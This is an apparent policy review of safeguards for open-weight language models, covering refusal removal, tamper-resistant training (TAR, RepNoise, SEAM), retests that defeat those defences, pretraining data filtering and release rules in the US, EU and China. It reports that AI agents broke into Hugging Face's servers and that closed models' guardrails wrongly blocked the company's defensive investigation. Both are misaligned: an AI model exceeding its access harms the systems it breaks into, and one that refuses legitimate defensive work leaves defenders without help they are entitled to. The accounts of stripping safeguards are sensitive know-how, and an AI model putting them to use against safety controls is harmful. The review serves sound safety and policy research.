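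Even if Weidmann's figure is several times too high, far more people download altered models than make them. By his count, each altered model has been downloaded about 3,700 times on average. Nearly all of these users already pay nothing to have a safeguard removed, so a further fall in the cost of removal from $2.50 to 25 cents would make almost no difference to them.

Altered versions also seem to appear sooner. Volkov says it took 20 days in 2024 for somebody to publish a good altered version of Llama 3 70B. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google told the Financial Times that this is "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

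### Training a model against simulated attacks

Meta trained Llama 2-Chat to behave safely as released. A developer who expects people to alter the weights can instead use tamper-resistant training, which aims to keep safeguards working after such changes. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the current model, measures how much of the unwanted ability the attack restores, and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same kind of attack restores less of it next time.

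Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed the best-known version, which they call TAR. If θ stands for the weights, the developer looks for the θ that minimises

λ₁ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and the average covers many attacks. L_safety is large if the attacked model has regained the unwanted ability, and L_ability is large if the model has become worse at other tasks. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two terms. The second term is needed because replacing the weights with noise would give perfect tamper resistance but destroy the model's other abilities.

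The results depended heavily on the choice of L_safety. When Tamirisa and colleagues chose it to maximize the attacker's training error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell, so an attacker only had to keep going. They got better results by training the model to remain uncertain about the dangerous subject even after an attack. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. With this objective, the simulated attacks eventually failed from beginning to end.

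Tamirisa and colleagues mostly used TAR to suppress knowledge, and treated refusals as a secondary test. They tried to remove weapons-related expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security from the tuned version of Llama 3 8B. They measured this knowledge with WMDP, a public test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that cover neighbouring expert subjects instead of the hazardous details themselves. They then attacked the model with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps (weight updates) long.

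The table gives the percentage of WMDP questions that the models answered correctly. A model that guesses gets 25 percent.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack (average) | Best rival method, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 |
| Computer security | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 |

Fine-tuning brought back most of the knowledge lost under the rival methods, while the scores of models protected with TAR stayed fairly close to guessing. However, the TAR models also scored 10.6 percentage points lower on average than the original on general exam questions outside each subject. A company that competes on such scores would be very reluctant to publish a model with that handicap, especially if its competitors' models don't have it.

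TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get past refusals succeeded 63.9 percent of the time against the TAR model and 72.5 percent against ordinary Llama 3. TAR also lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR therefore did not solve the problem exposed by the Llama 2 experiments, even according to its developers' own figures.

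### How the defences did on retesting

In the first version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this claim along with an earlier defence called RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful material into near-random noise. Its inventors had reported that a protected Llama 2-Chat still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

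Qi and colleagues reran the RepNoise experiment with the same model, code, data and scoring, but shuffled the training examples. The original code had always presented them in the same order, so every run of the attack gave the same result. They ran the attack five times with different random orders and found that shuffling alone could make it succeed. Changing the random seed could also make attacks on TAR succeed.

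Other small changes could have similar effects, such as using different standard software for the fine-tuning, slightly changing its settings, or altering the wording around the test questions. None of these changes took special skill. Qi and colleagues also used only the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their methods could resist, whereas a real attacker would have no reason to keep to those.

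They also found that a low WMDP score did not always mean that a model had lost the knowledge. Models that had supposedly unlearned something often still contained it in a form that was easy to recover. This makes figures like those in the table above harder to interpret, because a model that scores near 25 percent may contain no knowledge of a subject or may only have become bad at multiple-choice questions about it.

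Qi and colleagues compare a good safety claim to the rating of a burglar-resistant safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and its maker claims no more than that. The comparison is useful, but it makes model safeguards look stronger than they are, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while someone who breaks a model's safeguard can share the result.

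The retesters acknowledge that the defences may still make attacks take more effort in some cases, and that later versions may work better. Tamirisa and colleagues have since reduced their claim to "hundreds" of steps, in a version of their paper that cites the retest. They also report that TAR is less reliable against LoRA and against some attacks that differ from those used in its training. O'Brien and colleagues later left TAR out of their comparison of defences because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

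Casper and colleagues reviewed many defences and found that developers often report resistance to training on thousands of examples or more, but that in independent tests the best methods last only several hundred training steps. Those that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Someone who has already set up the training can continue past several hundred steps with little extra effort.

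In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues got past two safeguards, TAR and a newer defence called SEAM, without any fine-tuning. Training moves a model's weights in whatever direction reduces its error, and SEAM arranges the weights so that the direction that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse. An attacker who trains the model to be harmful should therefore end up with a useless one.

This does nothing against someone who edits the weights directly. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from three public tests that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after such an edit.

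| Test | No special defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

The figures after the edit somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a request as answered if any edited model answered it. When they chose ten variants in advance, they still got about 85 percent of the full effect on average. The TAR column is less certain than the others, because the paper elsewhere gives 77 percent instead of 33 percent for what appears to be the same HarmBench test.

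SEAM provided almost no protection, while TAR clearly made the edit less effective. But if the edited model still refuses too often, an attacker can fine-tune it, and the earlier retest suggests that this would work. Kuo and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals, which it had done poorly from the start, so their results are weak evidence of how well it suppresses knowledge. Their proposed fix, which adds the edit to the simulated attacks, lowered the success of the attacks they tested by 10 to 20 percent, so most of the problem remains.

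### Leaving the knowledge out

All these defences try to block access to dangerous material that the model has already learned. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining text. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text.

Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so nobody can read them all. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages:

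1. A simple program checks each document against a list of specialist terms. If a document contains fewer than two of them, it stays in the collection. This clears more than 90 percent of documents at very little cost.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The filter removes those that score above a threshold. The researchers had trained this small model on about 198,000 labelled examples, including dangerous-looking biology, ordinary biology and general text.

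The second stage used about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model itself. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 GPUs, so a company that can afford pretraining can afford this too.

For their strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every document that the list caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining. A milder version used the small model only in the last part of pretraining, where it roughly halved the share of documents removed. Both versions discarded a lot of harmless science, because the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something.

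O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could get 46 percent on the biology part of WMDP just by choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version in which the model has to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added version. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous material, lowered scores slightly more.

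When the researchers attacked the models, the filtered ones resisted 10,000 steps of hostile training, more than ten times what the defences added after pretraining could withstand. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. So filtering also protects developers from accidentally weakening a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it for a harmless purpose.

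O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. This is a big improvement on TAR, which lowered the protected models' scores by about ten points. But the tests were fairly simple, and the models were much weaker than leading open models of a similar size. Removing nearly a tenth of the training documents could have effects that only show up in a model capable of difficult scientific work.

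The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting the training text. WMDP's questions and accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and from this O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good set of training texts might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. They admit nobody knows how good the texts would have to be.

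That estimate is the weakest part of the argument. Scientific papers are often public, and an attacker would not need a polished research dataset. But the attackers people worry about most here are amateurs, who need the model because they lack expertise. Someone who can recognise and collect the relevant papers already has some of the knowledge the filter was meant to keep from them.

### What a filter cannot stop

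Filtering fails if someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another language model. Models answered from memory in a closed-book test, then were tested open-book with the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test because they could still read and reason, even though they hadn't learned the subject.

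Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This is a real weakness now that people routinely connect models to search engines. It matters less when a person can find the right paper themselves, since they could read it without a model. The difficult cases are those where a model can find and combine papers that an amateur could not. Casper and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one had directly tested in large models whether a model ignorant of a field is worse at such searches than one that knows it. It may well be, since human novices are usually worse at searching than experts.

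O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats to make them harder to retrain. This didn't help much and often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering pretraining data also doesn't teach a model to refuse. When other researchers removed toxic text from the data, their safety-tuned models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained with that text included. O'Brien and colleagues think their results differ from these because helping with virology requires precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or agree to a bad request without special knowledge. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that removing dangerous material could leave a model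 "naive" and unable to tell when someone is using it maliciously.

Hacking is probably the most important gap. A developer can remove a lot of virology from the training data and still have a good general model, but the skills for breaking into computer systems overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing software. A model that can find a flaw for a program's owner to fix can also find it for an attacker. Removing texts that describe attacks might make the model less familiar with known tricks, but it would still learn from ordinary code how programs work and go wrong. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove so much code that few people would want the model. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether models can work out dangerous things from harmless data that a filter lets through.

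This limits what filtering can do about current worries. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If an open model gains the same ability by being very good at programming, leaving a few subjects out of its pretraining data is unlikely to make it safe to publish.

Even in biology, the results of filtering are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss and another in which filtering narrower scientific topics did not give durable protection. These results are hard to explain because companies rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it. A filter may need to remove a whole field to work well, which would also make the model less useful to legitimate users in that field.

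### Later work on filtering

Two studies from 2026 support the main finding on smaller models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes a method that filters individual tokens rather than whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering takes far more computation to undo than defences added after pretraining, and that it reduces the unwanted ability more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, and the models that people worry about are often hundreds of times larger. Filtering would work better on those models if the trend continues, but a larger model may also learn more from whatever the filter misses.

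Filtering has also become the usual safeguard for models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect organisms such as animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, left out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* set out to measure, for the first time, how much training restores the missing ability in such models. The answer could easily differ from the one for language models, because an attacker needs sequences, many of which are in public databases, rather than explanations written by experts.

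Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained a model on filtered text and, during pretraining, also regularly trained it to become worse at predicting text on the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model protected by filtering alone before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

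If this held for larger models and dangerous subjects, an attacker would have to collect far more text, which would strengthen the weakest part of the case for filtering. But Glarou and Jaggi's result comes from a small model and has not yet had the kind of outside retesting that TAR and RepNoise failed. The inventors of those methods had also reported impressive figures. The evidence for filtering itself is stronger, since more than one group has found it hard to undo.

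*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. That assessment seems about right for knowledge of biological weapons. For scams, harassment and most hacking, there is still no comparable defence that keeps working after a model is published.

### Why a filtered base model might be safe to publish

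Filtering changes the argument about base models because the safeguard is already in the base model. Both the base model and the tuned one lack the filtered knowledge, so an attacker has to supply it whichever one they start from.

Let k be the cost of supplying that knowledge, including the work of collecting the text. As before, let c_tuned and c_base be the costs of making an unrestricted model from the tuned and the base weights. A misuser now pays c_tuned + k or c_base + k. If a developer withholds the base model, the misuser's costs rise by

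(c_tuned + k) − min(c_tuned + k, c_base + k) = c_tuned − min(c_tuned, c_base)

The k cancels out. Withholding the base model adds no more than it did without filtering, which for the largest Llama 2 model was roughly nothing. If k is tens of thousands of dollars, nearly all the protection comes from the filter, and people who download the base model face the same obstacle as everyone else. (This assumes that k is about the same for both models, which seems likely but is untested.)

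A successful version of TAR, like refusals that were hard to remove, would make the base model worth withholding, because the base model would still contain everything TAR had suppressed. Anyone who wanted to get around the TAR version of Llama 3 could download the ordinary Llama 3 that Meta had already published. Withholding only the base model therefore makes sense alongside strong safeguards added after pretraining, but these don't yet exist. It makes little sense alongside filtering, which is already available.

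O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models no formal instruction training, so the models count as base models here. They published the weights for other researchers to study, but not the text they had filtered out. For a lab that filters well, keeping that text private is more important than keeping the base model private, because an attacker would need the text to restore the missing knowledge.

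A lab that filters its training data has to decide what to remove before an expensive training run, and may not learn until the end whether the filter worked. It may also want its own hosted model to include knowledge of virology, to help doctors and vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a lab could give trusted users of a filtered model access to a separate database, since the model can still use information in its prompt. If the lab instead trains a second, unfiltered model for these users, it has to withhold both the base and tuned versions of that model.

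## What do labs and governments restrict today?

Most labs that publish a tuned model's weights also publish the base model, and the main policies and laws on open weights set no stricter rule for base models. The conditions in these policies and laws depend on what a model can do, how much computation went into it, or who wants to use it. Withholding only the base model is today mainly a choice that a few companies have made about particular models.

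### Which labs publish their base models

The table covers eight well-known open-weight releases from 2025. All of them included tuned weights.

| Release | Developer and date | Base weights published? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google, March 2025 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Meta, April 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba, April 2025 | For six of the eight sizes, but not the two largest |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI, July 2025 | Yes |
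| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai, July 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, August 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek, August 2025 | Yes |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, December 2025 | Yes |

Only OpenAI followed the narrow restriction completely. Alibaba followed it for its two largest Qwen3 models but published the base versions of the other six, which also lack reliable refusals. Alibaba may have worried about misuse of its strongest models, or it may not have wanted to give competitors its best starting point for building chatbots. Either motive would explain the pattern equally well, but the second seems more likely because Alibaba published the tuned versions of those two models.

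The other six developers treated the base model as something customers want. For example, Moonshot recommended Kimi K2's base version to researchers and builders who want full control over fine-tuning.

### Release in stages at Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines Lab released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in 2026. It then published its general policy, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, on July 31 of that year. The company plans to widen access to a model step by step, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

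The early stages of a release can include a hosted service that the company monitors, fine-tuning on the company's servers, and access for vetted people who defend computer systems. Publishing the weights is the most open option. These stages differ in who can use the model and how closely the company can monitor users, so they would work the same way for a base model as for a tuned one.

The company decides whether to move to the next stage based on whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its guardrails, and whether the outside world is ready for it. The world might be ready, for instance, because organisations can patch their software quickly or catch an attack in progress. A model could therefore fail today and pass a year later without any change to its weights. Meta's footnote about delaying the 34B Llama 2 model for more red teaming covered only the model's safety.

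The company acknowledges that waiting has a drawback, because defenders learn to cope with a capable model by working with it. But every extra user is also a possible attacker, so its answer is to start with defenders it has vetted and move through the stages fast enough that what they learn is still relevant. It gives no timetable, and a company that wants to publish quickly could interpret the same evidence more generously than one that doesn't.

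For Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab mostly considered marginal risk, because other open models were already as capable. It tested both models in three ways:

- Its own staff ran tests on weapons and hacking, on a broad set of harmful requests, and on harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages.
- Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI, for example, looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.
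- In a fine-tuning study, the company tried to bring out the worst the models could do.

It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open models posed. The fine-tuning study matters most for that conclusion, because the Llama 2 experiments showed that a tuned model's refusals are weak evidence of what people can make it do.

The company also asked whether Inkling might make an existing harmful ability easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound or is easy to customise. A tuned model is easier to use than its base model, so by this standard it deserves more scrutiny, which is the opposite of what the narrow restriction assumes.

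### DeepSeek's three tiers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy on December 3, 2026 that makes the release of a model's weights depend on how the model compares with others. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns each unreleased model to a tier in each area.

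Let c be the model's capability in one area, o the capability of the strongest existing open-weight model, and f the level of the frontier models that companies offer only through controlled services. The tiers are then:

| Tier | Condition | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | c < o | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | o ≤ c < f | Further analysis of the company's red lines, mitigation, and approval by a new ethics committee |
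| L3 | c ≥ f | Written evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

DeepSeek will not release a model if the assessment finds an unacceptable risk. It must also consider releasing L2 models in phases, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

DeepSeek's policy assesses the downloadable weights separately from its website and API (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026), so a model could be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download. The assessments are separate because the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). DeepSeek therefore leaves out those guardrails when it tests each model it might publish.

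This test is sensible but may not go far enough, because it leaves in place the refusals trained into the weights. None of these accounts mentions DeepSeek first fine-tuning the refusals away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did with Inkling. If DeepSeek skips that step, it could place a model in a lower tier than the model's real abilities warrant.

The same difficulty could affect base models. None of the accounts describes a separate tier or test for them. A base model may do badly on tests written for a chatbot until somebody tunes it. DeepSeek would get a more realistic result by testing a version tuned to help with every request and applying that result to both sets of weights.

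Because the tiers are relative, they move whenever another company publishes a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek has a model slightly better at hacking than any open one, which puts it in L2. If a competitor publishes a better one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. The tiers are based on marginal risk, and a model weaker than one already available adds little. But if several companies reason this way, the strongest open model can become steadily more dangerous while each release looks like a small step. DeepSeek's red lines are supposed to set an absolute limit, but they are only considered from L2 upwards.

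L2 also becomes very narrow when the best open model is nearly as good as the best closed one. A developer that improves its model slightly could then go almost directly from the loosest tier to the strictest.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from teams such as management, security, legal and product, and it may invite outside experts. People whose products depend on a release will therefore help decide whether it goes ahead. 刘 notes that we don't yet know whether companies will keep such commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

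### The argument over a ban in July 2026

Much of the public argument about open weights in 2026 followed Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. The model came out on July 16, and Moonshot uploaded the full weights on July 27, a day early, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Moonshot said Kimi K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beat some of them at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

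Within days, parts of the Trump administration were reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese models, as PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* recounts. One idea was to bar US companies from using them. This would restrict a model's users instead of its publisher, and it would cover Chinese models with or without safety fine-tuning while still allowing all American ones. The government would also have to decide whether a model still counts as Chinese after an American company has trained it further, much as a broad restriction on Llama 2 would have had to deal with Code Llama.

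On July 24, Nvidia and 24 other organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, published an open letter against restrictions. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), they accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer can't control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition, mainly for these reasons:

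- Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.
- When more people can examine a model, they find more of its weaknesses and can develop safeguards.
- If everyone depends on a few closed models, a failure or break-in at one company affects a great many people, and outsiders may not notice it.
- Open models let businesses and universities build on advanced AI at lower cost and without depending on one supplier.

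A recent incident supports the first argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus, but CBS News reports that their guardrails misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead. Refusals can hinder defenders as well as attackers, and a defender who controls the weights can remove those refusals. The incident shows that open models helped one technically skilled victim, but not that they help defenders more than attackers overall.

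Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, and the number of signatories eventually passed 70. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising because Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) only days earlier. Signing did not commit OpenAI to publishing any particular model, including the base models of gpt-oss.

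Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a July 27 statement on its website that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also thought that banning US businesses from using open-weight models would not address the danger, because people planning a biological attack are unlikely to be working for a law-abiding American company, and an authoritarian government could train its most dangerous model in secret and never publish it.

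He asked for three other measures:

1. The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and it should act against smuggling.
2. It should deter large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of somebody else's.
3. Governments should require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones.

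Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about whether openness favours defenders. He thought it at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, whereas making and distributing a vaccine takes years even if everything goes well. He wanted tests to settle such questions. Tests before release can show what a model can do, but they show less about how fast a society can respond, so they would settle only part of this disagreement.

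The third measure comes closest to restricting publication, but its effect depends on what happens to a model that fails the test, which Amodei did not specify. The test would do little to reduce the risk from open weights if the developer could fix a failure by adding refusals. If the developer instead had to show that the dangerous ability was gone even after hostile fine-tuning before publishing, the test would be a broad restriction on that model. Amodei did not ask for different treatment of base models, and this stricter test would make it unnecessary. He also mentioned research on training models in separable modules, which might allow a developer to publish a model without its most dangerous parts.

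Both sides had money at stake. According to Axios, critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned that closer scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic would benefit because it sells access to closed models. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains if thousands of organisations run models on their own hardware. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they aren't evidence of which side is right about biology.

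The argument over open weights extends to China. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing let Moonshot publish such a capable model. Some people took Xi Jinping's call for openness and sharing, in a speech on international AI development, as approval of further open releases. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that Xi then turned to risk awareness, security and controllability. DeepSeek's policy, published a few months later, would fit either reading, because it keeps the commitment to open weights but adds conditions for the strongest models.

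### US law since 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The order covered models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, even if their developers had added safeguards against such use. It therefore treated base models and tuned models alike. The order came out at about the same time as the Llama 2 experiments.

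The NTIA, the department agency that carried out the study, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, but it declined to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds for concern, and act if a model crossed them. The agency assessed how much risk open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. Thinking Machines later made the same marginal-risk comparison for Inkling.

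President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to publish open-source and open-weight models. The monitoring the NTIA recommended therefore lost much of its political support within a year. The reported 2026 discussions about Chinese models were a change of direction, but they concerned foreign competition and security more than safeguards.

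California has gone further than the federal government with a 2025 law requiring large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. That total includes computation for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The law applies to both open and closed models and does not forbid developers to publish weights.

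### Export controls

US export law can also restrict weights, because it can require a company to get a licence before sending certain technology abroad. But the export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can obtain without restriction, so a developer that puts its weights on a public website usually needs no licence for people abroad to download them.

The Biden administration kept to this principle in January 2025, when it first tried to control weights directly. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, again those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that restricting a model achieves little when people can download a better one. DeepSeek's lowest tier applies a similar comparison to its own releases. The Trump administration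 announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Under that rule, a company that published a tuned model but kept the base model private would have needed a licence to send the base weights to a foreign partner if pretraining had used enough computation. Anyone in the partner's country could still have downloaded the tuned weights. Whether the model refused harmful requests would not have affected the licence requirement.

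On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

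The directive treated access to a hosted model as an export, although customers receive only the model's answers and never its weights. It could not have restricted copies of published weights.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they apply before publication, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Controls on chips meet this condition, since they apply before anyone trains the model, and controls on private weights would too. Neither requires a government to distinguish base models from tuned ones, because both kinds of model come from the same pretraining run on the same chips.

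### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for published models. Since August 2025, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market has had to prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights and basic information about it public.

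Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that is free to download does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence limits use to research or excludes very large companies.

Developers also lose the exemption if their model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They then have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at

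6 × number of weights used per token × number of training tokens

For the largest Llama 2 model, this gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³, about a twelfth of the limit. Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the limit. Kimi K2 is much stronger than Llama 3.1, but it uses only about 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3 × 10²⁴, well under the limit. The Commission can designate a model below the limit if it is capable enough, and it will have to use that power more often as developers get more capability from each operation.

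The Act does not distinguish base models from tuned ones for these purposes. The Commission's guidelines treat everything the same developer does to a model after pretraining begins as part of that model's lifecycle. A base model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to pretrain is over the limit before any tuning starts, and its developer would still have the same duties if it published only the tuned version.

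The rules for people who modify somebody else's model are more important for the removal of refusals. Under the guidelines, a modifier normally takes on a model developer's duties only if

computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for the original model

The earlier experiments fall far below this threshold, if GPU-hours are a fair measure of computation. For the largest Llama 2 model, the threshold of a third of pretraining is about 573,000 GPU-hours. Lermen and colleagues spent at most $200, which would buy about 133 GPU-hours at $1.50 each, roughly 1/4,300 of the threshold. Jack Morris used 768 GPU-hours to turn gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model, about 1/90 of the threshold for that model. Even Code Llama 34B would have stayed below the threshold if a separate company had made it, because its 500 billion further training tokens are a quarter of the original 2 trillion.

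The threshold sensibly exempts small companies that adapt a model for honest purposes from a model developer's duties under the Act. It also exempts almost anyone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result, although other laws may apply to what people do with it. The original developer is largely responsible for foreseeing such a change, but only if the model has systemic risk.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, whether base or tuned. This power is the nearest thing in European law to a broad restriction, but it applies to one model at a time. An order would have little effect on open weights unless the Commission issued it before they were published.

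## Would a restriction on publishing weights hold, and what would it gain?

Withholding all weights avoids the weakness that defeats withholding only base models, because nobody outside the developer has a tuned model to alter. The restriction still has to work despite leaks and developers who don't follow it, and the harm it prevents has to outweigh the research and competition it ends. A rule that binds only some developers probably delays access to comparable models by months at best, and often not at all. That delay could be valuable for a model that helps people attack computers or make biological weapons, but it would have been worth little for most models published so far.

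### GPT-2 and the first LLaMA

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It published only a much smaller version because it was concerned that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. GPT-2 had no tuned version, so OpenAI was withholding a base model. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

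The next day Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that another group could train a copy in a month on 80 rented GPUs for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after some trial and error. He expected the whole effort to take at least a couple of months, and he thought the pause was useful because people could prepare. But he also thought that the most likely serious misuser was a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which could easily spend $100,000, while many of the small groups that might defend against such a campaign could not.

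Others reproduced the full GPT-2 model about six months after OpenAI announced it and withheld its weights. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, said he had made a copy and would publish it, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. On August 22 two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-weight version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had been publishing larger versions in stages, and it released the full model on November 5, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

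The restriction held for half a year against people with little money and no special access. It is doubtful that it prevented any harm, since the full model doesn't seem to have done much damage once it was public.

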